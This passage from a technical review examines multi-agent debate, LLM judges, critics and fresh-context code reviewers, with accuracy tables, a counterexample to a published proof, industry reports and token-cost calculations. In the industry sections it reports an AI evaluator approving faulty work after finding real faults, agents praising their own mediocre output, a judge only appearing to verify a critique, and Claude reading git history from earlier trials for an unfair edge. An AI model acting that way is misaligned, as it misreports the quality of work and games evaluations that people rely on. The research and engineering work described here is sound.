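Jurors vote without seeing one another's votes, which keeps them from conforming to the majority. But they all read a transcript that includes the judge's scores and feedback, so a mistake by the judge can influence all five votes.

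A multi-round debate ends when the gap between the two sides' scores stops changing much, or when the debate reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. In 1,200 evaluations, 58% of debates stopped by the second round. Forcing them to continue changed the verdict in 6% of cases.

A stable difference between the scores shows that the judge's judgment has stabilized, but it may still be wrong. One published prompt instructs the judge to give feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds", so a growing gap between the scores could result from the instructions.

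### More advocates for a bad answer

Harrasse and colleagues offer a proof that giving each answer several advocates makes the better answer stand out more. They model each side's score as the score of its best argument. They claim that if arguments for the better answer tend to score higher, the expected gap between the two sides' scores grows with the number of advocates.

The claim does not hold in general. Suppose that every argument for the better answer scores 10, while an argument for the worse answer scores either 0 or 10, with equal probability. With one advocate per side, the expected gap is 5. With three, the worse answer has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one argument that scores 10, so the expected gap falls to 1.25.

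The proof fails because it assumes that the better answer gains more from extra advocates. In this example, the better answer has nothing left to gain, while the worse one gets three chances to sound convincing. The proof's model also doesn't quite describe the system, which merges the arguments instead of choosing the best one. Experiments are needed to find out whether more advocates help.

### The effect of voting in D3

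The main experiment used GPT-4-Turbo in every role and measured how often the verdict matched the human one on three benchmarks.

| System | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per evaluation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

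The multi-round version used about 50% more tokens than the one-round version and was 1.2 points more accurate on each of the first two benchmarks. Harrasse and colleagues recommend it mainly for close or high-stakes cases. They report that it improved on the one-round version in 28% of cases and failed where the one-round version was right in 4%. If both figures were based on whether verdicts were correct, accuracy would have risen by about 24 points, so "improved" must mean something else.

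D3's lead over ChatEval depended on the model, falling from 6.9 points to 0.8 when Llama-3-70B filled every role. In that test, on 100 MT-Bench questions, a single judge scored 68.3%, ChatEval 73.1% and one-round D3 73.9%.

Harrasse and colleagues then varied the jury on MT-Bench. Swap consistency is how often the verdict stayed the same when they reversed the order of the two answers.

| Jury | Accuracy | Swap consistency |
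|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from having five jurors instead of one, as did most of the reduction in position bias. Voting should reduce position bias if that bias is partly random wavering between similar answers.

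One juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the plain judge in the main experiment. If this juror read the debate, doing so did not raise its score. If it didn't, it was equivalent to the plain judge, and the experiment never tested what a debate adds for one reader. Harrasse and colleagues did not test five judges voting without a debate, which would have been the most useful comparison. The gain is therefore good evidence that some form of voting helps, but poor evidence that adversarial argument does. The experiment also had no self-critique baseline.

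Some of the jury figures are hard to reconcile. On average, any two jurors with personas cast the same vote 89.5% of the time, so they disagree 10.5% of the time. Voting improves most on the average juror when three of the five jurors are right and two are wrong. Six of the ten pairs disagree in such a split, so with 10.5% disagreement these splits can occur on at most 17.5% of questions. In each one, the majority vote is right but only 60% of the jurors are, a gain of 40 points. Voting could therefore add at most 7 points (17.5% of 40) to the average juror's accuracy.

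If one juror with a persona scores 74.8%, the panel could reach at most 81.8%, but the reported figure is 85.1%. The panel's jurors may have been more accurate than the juror who judged alone, or the agreement rate may have been measured on different questions.

Personas helped mainly on subjective tasks such as writing, where they raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.9%. On objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, accuracy rose only from 80.1% to 80.6%. These figures can't come from the same runs as the overall result of 85.1%, which is higher than both. A larger gain on subjective tasks is still plausible. Ferreira and colleagues found that eccentric personas lowered accuracy on questions with definite answers, whereas professional perspectives may help a judge notice different qualities in an essay.

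### Judges that debate their verdicts

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with a stronger baseline, a majority vote among seven verdicts from the same model. In the debate, seven copies each gave a verdict, then read the previous responses and answered again. The debate ended when all seven agreed or after ten rounds, and a vote settled any remaining disagreement. This is the cooperative protocol applied to judging, since there was no critic or defender.

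The table shows the results on two benchmarks that ask a judge to choose the better of two responses.

| Model | JudgeBench: one verdict | JudgeBench: vote | JudgeBench: debate | LLMBar: one verdict | LLMBar: vote | LLMBar: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.3% | 59.5% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 60.8% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
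| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |

Debate beat the vote in seven of these eight comparisons, by as much as 4.1 points. Across all six benchmarks in the study, including ones that test general reasoning and questions with images, it won 15 comparisons, lost 6 and tied 1. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because debate did badly on a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench. On those tasks, Llama scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with debate.

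Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more accurate than a vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one judge starts with the right interpretation of the task and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Copies of one model can violate both assumptions. The losses on BIG-Bench show that the guarantee does not hold in every real debate.

The number of initial verdicts can't explain debate's gains over the vote, since both methods started with seven. But the debating judges had further rounds in which to reconsider, and no condition let judges revise their verdicts alone. Because both methods used separate instances, the experiment tests whether separate judges should exchange views, and can't show whether they do better than one context that argues with itself.

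The exchange also made the judges converge. At first, the number of the seven judges who were correct on a JudgeBench item varied widely, but after two rounds, usually either all were right or none was. Their unanimity after the debate was therefore little evidence that they were right, and it hid the original split.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues stop the debate once the judges' accuracy has stabilised. They fit a distribution to the number of correct verdicts in each round and stop when it has barely changed for two rounds in a row. In their tests, this ended debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Counting correct verdicts requires an answer key, so a designer would have to use the rule on labelled examples and then apply the resulting number of rounds to new work.

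### Two confident debaters who are both wrong

The systems described so far used the same underlying model for the judge and the debaters. Elasky and Nakasako instead paired stronger debaters with a weaker judge, as in proposals to use debate for supervising advanced models. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, and coding problems with automatic tests.

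The debaters wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions. The judge decided whether each solution was correct and could accept or reject both. The main baseline was consultancy, in which an adviser defends its own solution and nobody replies. In another condition, a plain judge saw the solutions without any arguments.

Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, the same in 4 and better in 1. Judges that saw only the solutions did as well or better in nearly every condition. So there was usually no gain to attribute to the exchange, let alone to separate contexts.

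Most of the damage came from the judge accepting wrong solutions. On the coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two debaters answer each other's objections confidently, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

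The averages for wrong solutions come from a minority of tasks, because both solutions were correct in 82% of the coding rounds. But debate still changed 21% of the judge's verdicts overall, compared with showing no arguments, and 76% of those changes made the verdicts less accurate. About 16% of all verdicts therefore got worse, while at most 5% got better.

When Elasky and Nakasako generated four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one, debate with one GPT-5-mini solution improved from 72.6% to 80.1% on ARC-AGI, while consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only condition in which debate won. The debaters' disagreements also often pointed to real ambiguities in the coding tasks. Of 1,140 tasks, early experiments found 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. An evaluator could use disagreement to find faults in its test material even if debate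 doesn't improve the verdict.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a follow-up with more capable models, reported more favourable results. One instance proposed a solution, and a second instance of the same model, the critic, decided whether it was correct. The critic fixed this verdict before either side made a speech, and it could agree with the proposer, so its disagreement could carry information, unlike an objection that the prompt requires every time.

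Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. Their companion article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also reports how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy | Judge checks for itself: debate |
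|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Competition programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Competition programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Competition programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

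Debate helped in the top three rows, where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no significant difference in the other two rows, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

One programming problem required a tree with *n* nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through a tree of three nodes with a requested sum of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

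In another case, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program did not contain, and rejected the objection with high confidence. Even a critique that identifies the exact fault can fail because the judge only appears to check it.

The gains of 14 to 16 points over consultancy may be larger than the gains over a plain judge. Consultancy made judges more inclined to accept solutions, so the critic may have partly offset the proposer's one-sided defence. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original prompt had lowered the consultancy score. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule about when debate helps.

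Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first speech gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. The defender seems to matter more in CourtEval, but that system instructs its critic to object. A system may need a defender mainly to answer objections that the critic would not have raised without such an instruction.

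The experiment did not test a self-critique by the proposer in its original context, so it doesn't show whether the critic needed a separate context. It also suggests that a critic may not help in a courtroom where every role runs on the same model, because the critic is no more capable than the judge, much as in the two pairings that gained nothing. An instruction to search for faults might still make the critic better at finding them. A designer can test this on labelled examples by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge that reads no critique. If a critic from a stronger model is clearly more accurate, its verdict alone may be enough for an ordinary evaluation.

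### Feedback on economics papers

Written feedback on research has no answer key, so Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, asked authors to rank three AI reports on their own meta-analysis by how useful the reports were for improving it. The study covered 44 meta-analyses in economics. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the others came from mad-research and paper-workshop, two debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built.

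The researchers preregistered their plan and expected the debate tools to win. They hid which system had written each report and gave all three reports the same template and length. On average, authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three, these differences imply an average rank of about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool. Paper-workshop used roughly 30 times as many tokens as the single pass.

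The baseline was again one plain call, but here it did better than the debate tools, so there is no advantage to attribute to separate contexts. Debate could still have found more errors, because Havranek and Irsova measured perceived usefulness and did not count the mistakes that each report caught. A fixed length may have forced the debate tools to leave out some of what they found, and researchers with finished papers may prefer advice that is easy to act on.

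Their comparison with AI judges casts doubt on many other tests of debate. Authors who remembered the report from their journal's human referee usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the referee's report last. Gemini, whose model family had written none of the AI reports, would have ranked paper-workshop first among them. A developer who relied on Gemini would have chosen the tool that used 30 times the tokens, against the preference of the people receiving the feedback.

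## Reports from working systems: calls, tokens and setup

Developers of coding tools use separate reviewers every day, and several have published what they learned. Their accounts cover what experiments mostly leave out, such as how much tuning a reviewer needs and what a large job costs. They are weak evidence that separation improves judgement, because nearly all come from companies that sell models or coding tools, and none compares the same reviewer with and without access to how the work was produced.

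### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer's account of getting Claude to build web pages and whole applications unsupervised. A harness is the software that calls a model, gives it tools and passes text between instances. According to Anthropic, agents that assess their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see it is mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

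The engineer therefore used separate instances for building and judging. Being a language model, the evaluator still tended to be generous towards the output of language models, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Khullar and colleagues needed no such tuning, but their patches either passed or failed their tests, whereas a whole application can fall short in many ways.

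Tuning the evaluator took several rounds. In early runs, it tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it argued that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own and rewrote the prompt. For design work, the engineer also gave it example assessments with detailed scores. Besides having a fresh view of the code, the evaluator could click through the running application in a browser. In a program for making video games, it found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and finished dragging. Even after tuning, it missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

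| Task and design | Model | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one instance | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, with planner, generator and evaluator | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified version of the same design | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The single instance built a game that did not respond to the controls, while the three-agent system built one that the engineer could play. The three-agent run cost about 22 times as much, partly because its planner expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features and the generator therefore built a much larger program. Anthropic reports only one run of each design and did not test a single instance with a $200 budget, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

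The costs of the music program are more informative because Anthropic lists them by phase. The planner and the first build cost $71.54. The evaluator's three rounds cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, and two further builds in response to its findings cost $42.77. Evaluation and repairs together added about 74% to the cost of planning and building once. Most of that was for repairs, which a system that only returns a score doesn't make. Some of the repairs were clearly needed. In the second round, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

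When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer simplified the design and had the evaluator check the finished build instead of each stage. The evaluator had become unnecessary on tasks that the newer model handled well alone, but it still helped with tasks at the limit of the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns more generally that harnesses rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that those assumptions go stale as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context window filled, so an earlier harness periodically restarted it in an empty one. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the restarts became "dead weight". This example concerns long tasks rather than biased judgement, so it does not show that separate reviewers will become unnecessary, but it is a good reason to retest a system without its reviewer whenever the model changes.

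### Fresh-context review at other companies

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a separate agent review Devin's code. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), about 58% of them severe. This worked best when the coder and the reviewer shared no context beforehand.

Yan gives two main reasons. A reviewer without the specification has to infer the code's purpose from the code itself, so it may question an insecure design that the user asked for. The reviewer also starts without the long history that a coding agent builds up over hours of work, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The second reason fits the exception that Tran and Kiela allow for models that use their context badly. Two bugs per pull request is evidence that review is useful, but Yan gives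 no figures for false alarms, and none for a reviewer that had the history, which would be needed to show that isolation helped.

Because the reviewer doesn't see the history, the coding agent has to check the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions. Otherwise, the two agents can loop or make changes nobody wanted. But the agent that wrote the code then makes the final decision, so self-attribution bias could return.

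Cognition's coding agent, by contrast, passes on a copy of its full context when it asks a stronger model for advice, because a model that receives only a selection may give poorly informed advice. A model suggesting the next step needs to know what the agent has already tried, though a reviewer of finished work may not.

GitHub's command-line coding tool, Copilot CLI, has a critic that is a separate agent running on a different model. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says the critic can read the code but not change it. GitHub (2026) announced in May that sessions running on a GPT model could use a Claude critic, while Claude sessions would continue to use a GPT critic. The critic is told to report only problems that matter and to say so if it finds none, so it is free to agree, unlike a courtroom critic.

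Copilot consults the critic at selected points, such as after planning a complex change or after repeated failures, and usually skips it for small changes. This is a simpler form of the selective debate that Fan and colleagues tested. GitHub says a model from another family brings "a genuinely different perspective" but reports no measurements. The research on correlated errors suggests the difference may be smaller than GitHub implies.

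At OpenAI, one underlying model both writes and reviews code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a large share of the severe ones with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. As its token budget shrank, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. This may be because the reviewer overlooked the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the code, or because the bugs in the two sets differed in difficulty. The test also could not credit the reviewer for finding previously unknown bugs.

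As OpenAI's reviewer, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changes. A designer can therefore withhold the author's explanation and still give the reviewer plenty of evidence.

### Counting the tokens

Providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a Stanford tool, uses the formula

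cost = (input tokens / 1,000,000) × input price + (output tokens / 1,000,000) × output price

The number of calls does not appear in the formula. It matters only through the text that each call has to read and write.

Suppose a piece of work is 2,000 tokens long, each role's instructions are 300 tokens and each output is 500. The system produces a first score, a critique, a defence and a final score. If one set of instructions covers all four steps, a single call uses 2,300 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

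In a four-turn conversation, the model rereads everything so far at each turn:

2,300 + 3,100 + 3,900 + 4,700 = 14,000

Four isolated calls can each receive the work, their own instructions and all the earlier outputs:

2,300 + 2,800 + 3,300 + 3,800 = 12,200

The isolated calls use 1,800 fewer input tokens because no role receives another role's instructions. A stricter design hides the first score from every later role, which reduces the total to 10,700. All three designs generate 2,000 output tokens. Isolation therefore uses more tokens than a single call, but no more than a conversation with the same steps.

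The table adds a single fresh-context review and a debate in which two debaters take turns and a judge then decides. Each debater reads the work, its instructions and all earlier speeches. The dollar figures use the prices Hazy Research lists for GPT-4o, which are $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4o is an older model, and prices vary between models and change often, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the dollar amounts.

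| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per 1,000 pieces of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh-context review | 1 | 2,300 | 500 | $10.75 |
| Self-debate in one call | 1 | 2,300 | 2,000 | $25.75 |
| Four isolated calls, first score hidden | 4 | 10,700 | 2,000 | $46.75 |
| Four isolated calls, all earlier outputs visible | 4 | 12,200 | 2,000 | $50.50 |
| Four turns in one conversation | 4 | 14,000 | 2,000 | $55.00 |
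| Debate, one round and a judge | 3 | 8,400 | 1,500 | $36.00 |
| Debate, three rounds and a judge | 7 | 26,600 | 3,500 | $101.50 |

For *R* rounds of this debate, the total number of tokens read is

(2*R* + 1) × (2,300 + 500*R*)

The total number of tokens read is the number of calls multiplied by the average number of tokens each call reads. Both grow with the number of rounds, so the total eventually grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds would require reading 153,300 tokens, about 18 times as many as one round. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that reading made up most of the extra tokens in debate. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, long transcripts overflowed some context windows.

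Real costs can be much higher than these. Models that reason before they answer may write far more than 500 tokens, and every isolated role has to reason from scratch. Code reviewers also read files beyond the change. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and checks their findings against how the code behaves. Reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, more than a thousand times as much as the single review in the table. A team that runs the service after every update to a pull request pays for a new review each time.

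People's time can cost more than the tokens. Trębacz and colleagues judge the value of reporting a finding by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves 30 minutes, checking any finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Reporting a finding is then worthwhile only if it is at least 43% likely to be correct. A critic that always objects could easily fall below that level, even if its calls cost almost nothing.

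### Caching and waiting time

Many providers offer prompt caching. They store the processed opening of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded coding sessions, therefore prices the cached opening, the new input and the output separately. In its analysis, generating text is not the most expensive part, contrary to a common assumption.

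If storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price, and each turn of the conversation reuses everything before it, the conversation's 14,000 tokens cost as much as about 6,600 uncached ones. If the isolated calls cache only the 2,000-token work, the design that shows all earlier outputs costs as much as 7,300 uncached tokens, and the stricter one as much as 5,800. Caching therefore makes the conversation cheaper than the first isolated design but not the second, and the differences become small.

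These savings require putting the work before the role's instructions, so that all four calls have the same opening. Prompts that begin with "You are the critic" or "You are the defender" differ from the start and can't share a cache.

Caching does not leak information between roles, because each instance still reads only its own prompt. UT Austin teaching slides recommend caching the stable opening of the prompt, "not the answer". Reusing stored answers would defeat the purpose of a panel, since all five requests for a verdict would return the same one.

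The total time depends on which calls have to wait for others. In the stricter isolated design, the first score and the critique can run at the same time, but the defence has to wait for the critique, and the final score has to wait for the defence. If each output takes 10 seconds, the process takes about 30 seconds, compared with 40 for the conversation. Self-debate in one call also takes about 40 seconds, because the model writes all 2,000 tokens in sequence.

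Debaters can also write their speeches at the same time within each round. A debate with three rounds and a judge then takes four steps instead of seven, and the number of tokens read falls from 26,600 to 25,100. Writing at the same time also removes the advantage that Carro and colleagues found for the second speaker.

Parallel calls can reduce the savings from caching, because a call can reuse the opening of a prompt only after the provider has stored it. To keep those savings, a designer may have to start one call slightly before the others. Running agents in parallel also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Anthropic's code review service does this and still takes 20 minutes on average.

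### What each role should receive

A fresh-context reviewer needs the request, the work, the criteria and any evidence needed to check the work. The defender also needs the critique, and the final judge needs both arguments. The designer can leave out the author's explanation, its private reasoning and any earlier scores.

It is easy to remove too much context, as in the booking function that looked correct without the request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. This is especially useful with isolated contexts, because frequent "Unknown" answers can reveal that the designer has withheld something important. Anthropic also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion rather than one for all of them. This adds calls, but it prevents an impression of the writing style, for example, from influencing the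 accuracy score.

If a judge compares two answers, the designer should run it twice with the order reversed and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judging calls. It also limits caching, because the two prompts differ from the first answer onwards.

### Leaks between contexts

An instance that can open files may read much more than its prompt. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials. A reviewer with access to a repository could similarly find the author's explanation in the description of a change, or a critique that an instance in another role had saved.

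In Anthropic's application builder, the generator and evaluator communicated through files, so the evaluator had its own context. In the first version, they also agreed on what would count as finished before the generator wrote any code. The evaluator therefore judged the work by a standard that the generator had helped set, which may be sensible for building software but makes the evaluator less independent.

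Shared instructions can lead several reviewers to make the same mistake. Anthropic inserts a project's REVIEW.md file into the prompt of every agent in its code review service. If the file contains a mistaken rule, all the agents may follow it, and their agreement will not reveal the error.

To prevent leaks, a designer can give each role a clean folder, leave out the project history and turn off any memory that carries over between sessions. The designer can test this setup by putting an unusual phrase in the author's notes and searching the reviewer's logs for it.

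### Failed calls and logs

More calls mean more chances of failure. If each call fails 1% of the time independently, at least one call fails in 3.9% of four-call evaluations and 6.8% of seven-call ones. If the defence call fails, the judge reads only one side of the case, so the system should not continue without it. It can retry the call with the same input and, if that fails too, report that it has no verdict.

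A failed review can also look like a completed one. Anthropic's code review service does not automatically retry a review that fails or times out, and the check on the pull request ends with the same neutral status as after a successful review. The check's title mentions the error, but software that reads only the status would miss it and might treat the absence of findings as a good result.

Logs should record the exact input and output of every call, along with the model version, the number of tokens and the time taken. Without the inputs, nobody can tell afterwards what each role was able to read. The system can keep this record without showing it to the roles. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores each session's full log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new copy of it can read the log and resume from the last event. People still have to read some of the transcripts.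 Anthropic's engineer discovered that the evaluator was dismissing real faults only by reading the evaluator's logs.

### The cost of a single fresh review

A single fresh-context review is the form of separation that uses the fewest tokens. In the token example, it uses less than half as many as self-debate in one call because it writes only one output. It also needs very little setup. UT Austin teaching slides show how to do it with two commands. The first saves the code changes to a file, and the second starts a new Claude session with instructions to read that file and return only actionable findings.

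After a long working session, a fresh review may be cheaper than asking the author to check its own work. If the conversation already contains 100,000 tokens and the review instructions add 300, a self-review reads 100,300 tokens, compared with 2,300 for a fresh review. Even if the whole history is cached at a tenth of the normal price, the self-review's input costs about 4.5 times as much. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* also warns that long threads may cost more to run than fresh short ones. The fresh reviewer may lose some of the saving if it has to reread files.

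For small tasks, Anthropic advises staying in the main conversation because the overhead of a separate agent outweighs the benefit. This advice applies less to a judge scoring someone else's essay, because the judge has no history of writing the essay to leave behind.

A designer who wants a second opinion can run two fresh reviews at the same time. At the prices in the table, together they would cost $21.50 per 1,000 pieces of work, less than the $25.75 for self-debate in one call. Disagreement between their verdicts could be a useful warning.
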